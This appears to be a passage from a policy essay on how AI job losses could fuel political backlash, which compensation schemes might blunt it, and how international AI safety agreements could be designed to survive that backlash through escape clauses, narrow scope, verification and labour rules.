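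Comparisons between countries provide some evidence that compensation reduces the backlash. Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas found that high unemployment was associated with more radical-right votes in European Parliament elections only where unemployment benefits or protection against dismissal were weak. In a later study of individuals, they found that policies such as unemployment benefits and minimum wages could reduce radical-right voting among the people those policies covered.

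The results for automation are less encouraging. Gingrich tested whether early retirement, public services or protection against dismissal weakened the link between routine work and voting for right-wing populists, and none did. The link was stronger where governments spent more on services. Gingrich's measure of routine work includes some professionals who gain from computers, which may have hidden an effect on the workers who lose.

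Survey data from 14 European countries between 2014 and 2018, broken down by occupation, are mixed. Strong job protection and spending on training and job search were associated with more radical-right voting among highly specialised workers and among routine workers in the least skilled jobs.

Voters' views about who deserves help could explain this. Radical-right voters tend to favour spending on pensions and health care, and to oppose more spending on unemployment benefits, retraining and education. Many believe these programmes reward immigrants or people who avoid work. Radical-right parties have made similar choices in office. Austria's Freedom Party introduced early retirement for people with 40 or 45 years of paid work, and accepted cuts for workers with broken employment records. The usual proposals for workers displaced by AI, such as retraining and longer unemployment benefits,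 are therefore the forms of compensation these voters like least.

The timing of the help matters too. Most of the routine workers who turned to the populist right in Kurer's study still had their jobs, so unemployment benefit would have paid them nothing. Early retirement might reassure such workers more, but it would not help graduates whom firms no longer recruit.

What workers blame for job loss also affects whether they want compensation. In *Labour market risks and preferences for EU unemployment insurance*, Nicoli, Sacchi and colleagues (2024) asked people in 13 European countries to choose between versions of a hypothetical scheme in which EU members would share the cost of unemployment. People worried about automation preferred generous benefits with few conditions, while people worried about migration preferred smaller benefits with more conditions. People worried about globalization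 also wanted generous benefits but, unlike those worried about automation, wanted national governments to run the scheme.

This is encouraging for international cooperation, since people who blame machines for job losses seem willing to solve the problem jointly with other countries. But if a politician persuades the same people that migrants caused their job losses, they may no longer want either generous benefits or joint schemes. The survey took place in 2018, when few people had heard arguments about such schemes, and it measured preferences rather than votes.

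### What a job provides besides pay

Compensation may also fail because it replaces only money. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with funding from Google DeepMind. Jacobs models the payment that would persuade a worker to give up a job:

payment needed = salary + (value of the job apart from pay − value of life without it apart from income)

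Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year and values the purpose and company of nursing at $20,000 a year more than the free time gained by leaving. Under this model, the nurse would need $80,000 a year to be as well off without the job, so even a benefit equal to full pay would be too little. A clerk on the same salary who values the free time at $12,000 a year more than the job's purpose and company would need only $48,000.

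Jacobs sorted workers into four types by how important they said various things were to their working lives. Jacobs then asked whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income, in a series of offers from 60% to 120% of their current salary, and separately how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income.

| What the worker values most | Share of workers classified | Would refuse even 120% of salary | What a majority would do with a basic income |
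|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contribution to society | 33% | 23% | Volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | Rest, travel or hobbies |
| Company and belonging | 23% | 17% | Volunteer or care for others |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | Look for paid work or start a business |

Among all workers, 20% would refuse 120% of their salary. The types were spread fairly evenly across income groups and between office and manual jobs. The classification is rough, because about a third of the people in the table gave their top score to more than one thing and Jacobs used a rule to break these ties. Also, the Indian participants were mostly graduates who answered online.

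The same figures show that money would satisfy most people. About three-quarters of workers would leave for their full salary, and slightly more than half would leave for 80% of it. Those who valued purpose asked for only about 2% to 6% of salary more than those who valued pay, or $1,100 to $3,500 a year on a $60,000 salary. But the survey offered people a secure income that they could turn down. Workers who are laid off have no such choice, and their benefits are lower and usually run out within months. The survey therefore supports Jacobs's point that income alone would fail some workers, but it also suggests that income for life at near full pay would be far more popular than anything governments now provide.

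### AI threat and political pessimism

Jacobs also found that people who thought AI was likely to replace their own job were less pessimistic than others about AI's effect on their country's politics. This may be because many of them were optimistic about AI in general. Among people who expected to be replaced, 54% of those who valued status, 44% of those who valued purpose and 23% of those who valued pay thought AI would increase the work available in their industry.

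The result reverses for people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. They were more pessimistic about its political effects, and this link was stronger among people who valued purpose, company or status than among those who valued pay. In Britain, where the survey asked further questions, people who expected this harm were also more likely to think the system was rigged for the rich and powerful.

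These are associations, and Jacobs makes no causal claim. Gloomy people may expect the worst for both jobs and politics. The measures of harm to an industry and harm to politics also come from similar questions about AI's effects, so people who dislike AI may rate both badly. Most importantly, a person's fear for their own job had no significant link with planning to vote for a right-wing or populist party in any of the four groups. That is some evidence against the claim that fear of AI already drives people to such parties, though fear of losing one's own job is different from actual job losses in one's town.

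### What a displaced clerk would receive

In a hypothetical American state, unemployment benefits pay half of a worker's previous wages for up to 26 weeks. An insurer there replaces a 52-year-old claims clerk with an AI system. The clerk earned $60,000, close to the American median for full-time work, and after 26 weeks finds a job that pays $45,000.

Suppose Congress revived wage insurance under the old trade rules and extended it to job losses caused by AI. The insurance paid half of a worker's wage gap, up to $10,000 over two years. Half of the clerk's $15,000 gap is $7,500 a year, or $11,250 over the remaining year and a half, so the clerk would receive the $10,000 maximum.

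| | Income over two years | Share of what the old job would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old job | $120,000 | 100% |
| New job after 26 weeks, no help | $67,500 | 56% |
| With $15,000 of unemployment benefit | $82,500 | 69% |
| With $10,000 of wage insurance as well | $92,500 | 77% |

The two payments cover a little under half of the loss. If the clerk's pay does not recover after the insurance ends, the clerk will earn $15,000 less a year until retirement at 67, a total of $195,000. The clerk could instead spend both years retraining on income support, if the rules allowed it. That would bring in only $60,000 in the short run, but could raise later earnings if the gains Hyman found also apply to office workers.

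A graduate whom the same insurer would have hired in an ordinary year would receive nothing, because American unemployment benefit generally requires recent earnings and wage insurance requires a previous wage. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues more broadly that governments did not design the system for major shifts in the structure of employment. Since AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs, a programme for laid-off workers would miss many of the people AI has affected.

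### Insurance and retraining

The American debate has gone from almost no proposals to many within a year, but compensation remains a tiny part of what parliamentarians say about AI and work. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) divides the proposals into four kinds: "brakes" slow the automation of jobs, "steers" push employers and workers towards better choices, "buffers" cushion losses, and "shifts" change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter working week.

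Most insurance proposals are buffers. The economist Robert Litan's *Wage insurance* (2016) argued for the policy and suggested that both American parties might support it. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) gives the details and costs of what it presents as a new way to protect workers from disruption. The wage insurance in the clerk's case shows why such a plan could be affordable. Goldman estimates net losses of 11,000 jobs a month, or 132,000 a year, and paying that many people $10,000 each would cost about $1.3 billion a year. Goldman also forecasts 15 million displaced workers over a decade, and paying the same amount to 1.5 million people a year would cost $15 billion, or about 0.2% of federal spending.

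A low cost also suggests a small political effect, because few people receive much money. Wage insurance might reassure people who still have jobs if they knew about it, but unemployed people get nothing from it until they find work. Insurance that paid all 15 million displaced workers their full wage of $60,000 a year would cost $900 billion a year if none of them found another job, about as much as the United States spends on defence.

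The plan in *Resilient by Design* is meant to avoid paying for the worst case too early. Its first tier would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Its second would guarantee an income if job losses proved large and lasting. Anthropic's economic framework is also tiered. According to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, the framework's milder scenario includes training grants, wage insurance and looser rules on occupational licences. Anthropic has an interest in policies that make rapid AI adoption easier to accept, though this doesn't make the policies wrong.

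The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify waiting. Fetzer's study of the cuts supports acting early, because people seem to react strongly when support disappears at a bad time. Acting early would also give people who still have jobs time to learn that the programme covers them.

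Many of these plans rely on training. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls skills the most powerful defence against technological disruption. Brookings is more doubtful, because training does not create jobs and the American training system often fails to teach what employers need. Training for occupations with known shortages, such as skilled nursing and the building trades, avoids part of this problem, but it may still disappoint people who wanted to stay in their own profession, such as lawyers.

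In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run the benefits and retraining, so that workers gain a collective voice as well as money. Unlike ordinary insurance, unions offer the company and standing that some of Jacobs's respondents valued in their jobs. The decline of unions may also help explain why left-wing parties gained so little from automation. Under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so American unions would start from a low base. Unions in Denmark and Sweden already run unemployment funds, yet radical-right parties won about a fifth of the vote in Denmark in 2015 and in Sweden in 2022.

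### Limits and taxes on automation

Limits on automation can protect people who still have jobs, whom insurance for laid-off workers doesn't cover. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills in other states would require employers to assess the effects of automation before introducing it. The cost of such limits falls mainly on customers, students or taxpayers, who go without any savings AI might have brought, rather than on the government's budget.

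Anxious workers probably prefer these limits to a benefit they hope never to need. But a limit on work that can be done elsewhere may only drive that work away, as with Northland's animators, and the employers who lose it might then ask for protection from their competitors.

Taxes on automation are meant to slow it without banning it. About a decade ago Bill Gates suggested a tax on robots, which would give workers time to adjust and raise money to retrain them. Proposals now include a tax on companies' use of AI, and New York legislators have introduced bills to tax companies that replace workers or to withhold subsidies from those companies. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want the government to encourage tools that make workers' skills more valuable, and Brookings credits them with arguing that the tax system should treat workers and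 machines more evenly.

American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so a worker on $60,000 costs $64,590. The employer would save money by replacing that worker with an AI system that does the same work for $62,000, although the worker would be cheaper without the tax. Cutting the payroll tax or taxing AI use at more than 4.2% would remove the incentive in this case. The payroll tax funds pensions and health care for older people, so a cut would have to be funded some other way. A tax on AI use would raise money but also discourage uses that help workers.

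No study has measured how an automation tax affects votes. Such a tax could appeal to people who are angry at technology companies without blaming foreigners. But a country whose AI comes mostly from abroad would be taxing foreign products, and the United States has already threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports over other countries' digital taxes.

### A public share in AI companies

Another way to compensate people is to make them owners. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 American policymakers were considering government stakes in AI companies. Anthropic has proposed investment accounts for every American, and CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* argues for policies that turn wage earners into asset owners.

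If the government owned shares in AI companies and divided the income among all adults, the money would reach graduates who never found a job and workers who fear losing one, but the payments would be small at first. Suppose the government held 10% of two AI companies worth $1 trillion each, and the shares paid 4% a year. The $8 billion income would give each of about 270 million American adults roughly $30. The payments would matter only if the companies became many times more valuable or the government took a much larger share. The government would also have to buy the shares, unless the companies gave them away or it took them in place of taxes.

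Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between several hundred and two thousand dollars, and it is popular enough that politicians find it hard to cut. A national AI dividend might be similarly popular. It could also make voters more nationalist about AI, because everyone would gain when their own country's companies beat foreign ones. An agreement that slowed those companies down would then cut every voter's dividend.

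## Can AI agreements be designed to survive a backlash?

Some design choices should help an AI agreement survive a hostile turn in domestic politics. The best-tested is a clause in trade agreements that lets members break the rules temporarily if they accept a penalty, but such a clause would be dangerous in an agreement on AI safety. Experience with arms control suggests that a government can defend an agreement more easily if it can prove that its rival complies, but in return it would have to let the rival inspect its own AI.

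### Paying to break the rules

Most trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend a promise for a time without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a game-theory model to explain why. Governments cannot know how much protection their voters will demand in five years. If they can only comply fully or withdraw, a severe shock leads them to withdraw. The agreement survives if they can break a rule, accept a penalty and return to compliance. The other members tolerate the breach because they may need the clause themselves.

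The clause works only if a government has to give up the right amount to use it. Suppose belonging to an agreement is worth 10 to Northland's government. Breaking the rules for a year would gain it 2 in an ordinary year, 6 in a year of rising layoffs and 15 in a severe slump. Complying brings 0, suspending the rules under the clause brings that year's gain minus the amount given up, and leaving for good brings the gain minus 10.

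| Price of suspending | Ordinary year | Rising layoffs | Severe slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends |
| 4 | Complies | Suspends | Suspends |
| 12 | Complies | Complies | Leaves |

If the penalty for using the escape clause is 1, Northland never keeps its promise. If it is 12, the clause makes no difference, and Northland leaves the agreement in the slump as it would have without one. If it is 4, Northland complies in ordinary years and remains a member throughout. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical countries bargaining in advance would choose a moderate penalty.

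The history of trade rules fits the idea that countries use an escape clause less when the consequences of using it are heavier. Countries that used the main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had to compensate exporters or accept retaliation, and they used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping rules, which allow tariffs on goods sold unfairly cheaply and burden the importing country less, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Negotiators later made the main clause easier to use by barring retaliation for the first three years a country uses it.

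These figures show that governments prefer easy exits, but not that exits make agreements stronger. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested whether they do by comparing countries whose own laws let them use antidumping tariffs with countries that had no such laws. Countries with these laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, and they promised lower tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs. A government that already plans to open its markets may pass an antidumping law to prepare, which would produce the same pattern, though Kucik and Reinhardt used a statistical method that tries to allow for this. Their test measured joining and making concessions, so it is only indirect evidence that a clause keeps members in during a backlash.

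### An escape clause for AI

Arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses. The main American–Soviet missile treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, but not suspend its obligations for a year and then return. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders need such clauses less in arms control, because the public is less involved and the military often helps to negotiate. Agreements on testing AI models currently resemble arms control in this way. Mass layoffs could make them more like trade agreements, and by then it would be late to add an escape clause.

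A temporary breach also does more lasting damage to a safety rule than to a trade rule. If Northland raises its steel tariff for two years and then lowers it, most of the trade can resume. If Northland suspends a limit on training runs for a year, its companies can train a more dangerous model and keep it afterwards, and thieves could copy it. Southland would expect this and might suspend its own limit.

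The timing of AI layoffs could make this worse. Rosendorff and Milner's model assumes shocks hit each country independently, although they say their main result would hold if shocks coincided. That may be true of tariffs. But if a recession brought AI layoffs to both countries at once and both suspended their safety limits, no limits would remain just when both had the strongest reasons to race.

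An escape clause for AI should therefore cover only promises that a government can safely suspend and resume later. For example, Northland might stop recognising Southland's test results for a year, or delay its payment to a joint testing centre. It would still have to report incidents and obey limits on the largest training runs. In exchange for the suspension, it could have to accept extra inspections, which would also reassure Southland.

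Southland would also need to know whether Northland's political emergency was real. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies this problem in trade, where governments know more than their partners about the pressure they face. An agreement could, for example, permit suspension only after unemployment had risen by two percentage points. But the unemployment rate can miss reduced hiring, and governments control their own statistics.

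An agreement could instead expire after five years unless its members renewed it. Rosendorff and Milner think renegotiating a whole agreement takes more work than including an escape clause. For AI, the extra work may be small, since negotiators would have to update any technical thresholds every few years anyway.

### Keeping safety apart from trade

A narrow agreement gives an angry public less to object to. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China each strengthen their own safety work and share limited information about threats and testing. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes a more demanding but equally narrow proposal in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. The two governments would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research,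 and pause specified kinds of development when those signs appeared. Neither plan would require them to settle their disputes over tariffs, censorship or jobs.

Nationalists can also find reasons to support narrow talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defend such talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to reveal less.

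The history of naval agreements suggests that narrow ones can survive bad relations. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and other incidents at sea, and kept using them after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. President Carter responded to the invasion by asking the Senate to postpone a vote on SALT II, a much broader treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers.

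A similar agreement with China, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, has been less durable. Under it, the American and Chinese armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting its structure for AI talks. China cancelled the military meetings in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Separating AI safety talks from trade should protect them from tariff disputes, but not from a military crisis.

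The main objection to narrow agreements is that they reduce countries' bargaining power. Suppose that Northland gains 5 from inspecting Southland's data centres and Southland loses 3. Southland will refuse an agreement that covers only inspections. If Northland also sells Southland chips, from which Southland gains 4 and Northland loses 1, Northland gains 4 overall and Southland gains 1. But if a backlash raises the Northland government's loss from the chip sales to 6, the package leaves Northland 1 worse off, and the inspections end along with the sales.

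Linking issues can also fail from the start. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement, and the number of Jews it allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

Narrow agreements are therefore best suited to measures that both sides already want, such as incident warnings. More demanding measures will require offering something in return, and negotiators could look for something that wouldn't upset workers at home. Southland might want software for testing models or defences against cyberattacks, and providing these wouldn't hurt Northland's factory districts.

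### Proving that a rival complies

Voters who fear losing work to a rival country will be especially angry if that country cheats. A government can answer them if it can show that the rival is complying. In 1988 the US Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve a treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's missile sites. The inspections ended in 2001, long before the United States left the treaty.

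A treaty with good verification can still fail. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, even though scientists had spent two decades preparing methods to check compliance. Opponents argued that the system could miss small explosions. The missile treaty also had the support of Ronald Reagan, whom conservative senators trusted, so inspections alone do not explain why the Senate approved it.

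Monitoring also reveals secrets, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. States therefore refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count. Broader limits would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted because they might expose its weaknesses.

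Suppose a treaty needs 67 votes in Northland's 100-member senate. With light monitoring, 55 senators support it and the others suspect that Southland will cheat. With moderate monitoring, support rises to 70. With intensive monitoring, it falls to 60 because some supporters now fear that Southland's inspectors will steal secrets. The treaty passes only with moderate monitoring, which Southland must also accept.

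There may be no level of monitoring for AI that would catch cheating without exposing secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks), considers a rule that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs and allow monitoring of them. The same data centre might train commercial models and serve military programmes, and records of its chip use could show how fast a company runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Better analysis would catch more cheating but also uncover more secrets. The inspected state would then share less, its rival would become more doubtful, and the rival's politicians would demand more access.

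Daley also warns that politicians, not technical experts, decide how much verification is adequate. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of the ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavern, which was possible but difficult. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise point to any imaginable way of hiding a training run.

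Daley suggests designing monitoring to reveal only whether a state has complied, and letting that state check what the monitors collected. Independent experts could also test possible ways to cheat before negotiations become heated. This would give a government evidence against exaggerated claims, although a determined opponent could still reject the experts.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, they argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate, and discuss how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For example, to check that a company had trained no undeclared model above a certain size, a government might combine inspections,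 cryptographic records that hide the company's methods, and monitoring equipment in data centres. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, so a president could not yet rely on them to persuade a sceptical Senate.

Lessons from arms control apply best to large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of power, and less well to how people use AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that AI is a general-purpose capability, unlike weapons that inspectors can count and cap. Developers can also make some models more capable by giving them more computing power to answer questions, without a new training run that monitors could detect.

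Political turmoil does not always prevent arms control. Vaynman argues in a book on the subject that leadership changes and social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach agreements, some with light monitoring and others with intensive inspections. A backlash over jobs could therefore create an opening for an AI agreement. But verification can address only the complaint that a rival such as China is cheating, not the job losses themselves.

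### Labour rules and shared gains

Trade negotiators have tried to win workers' support more directly. The North American Free Trade Agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico came with a side agreement on labour, which mainly required each country to enforce its own labour laws. The side agreement did not win over American unions, and most Democrats in the House of Representatives voted against the trade deal, which passed by 234 votes to 200. Over the following two decades, complaints under the side agreement led to no fines or trade sanctions.

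The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 has stronger labour rules. They let the United States act against an individual Mexican factory that denies workers their right to organise. After the first such case, workers at a General Motors plant in Silao voted to join an independent union. The main American union federation endorsed the agreement, which passed the House by 385 votes to 41. The labour rules probably helped win that support, but the agreement also required more North American content in cars, and President Trump had threatened to leave NAFTA if Congress rejected the new agreement.

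Rewards can also improve working conditions. From 1999 the United States let Cambodia sell it more clothing if Cambodian factories treated workers better, and the International Labour Organization inspected the factories. This worked partly because Cambodia wanted the sales and because inspectors could visit the factories.

These rules were meant for workers who competed with lower-paid or less protected workers abroad. A Mexican union does not help an American clerk who loses her job to software. A closer equivalent for AI would be minimum rules shared by several countries, such as requiring companies to give several months' notice before replacing staff with AI. Like a joint limit on AI in film studios, such minimums would mainly protect work that companies can move abroad, and employers would probably oppose them.

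An AI agreement could also share the gains from AI among its members. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and almost every country has joined. Similarly, India or the Philippines might accept safety rules in return for cheap access to compute, which could help them replace lost call-centre jobs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current AI applications. Preserving access would keep many businesses and users from opposing the agreement, but it would do little for displaced workers.

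The European Union has a fund that helps workers who lose their jobs in large restructurings, and since 2021 it has covered job losses caused by automation. Attaching a similar fund to an AI agreement would give displaced workers a reason to defend the agreement. But taxpayers in the countries that paid the most might object to supporting foreign workers, and nationalist politicians could campaign on this.

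Labour rules and shared funds also make an agreement more visible, because they bring unions, employers and political parties into the debate. Labour rules would be especially hard to negotiate with China, which does not allow independent unions. These additions make more sense for an agreement that already requires sacrifices and a legislature's approval, such as a limit on compute, than for an incident channel that officials can run alone.
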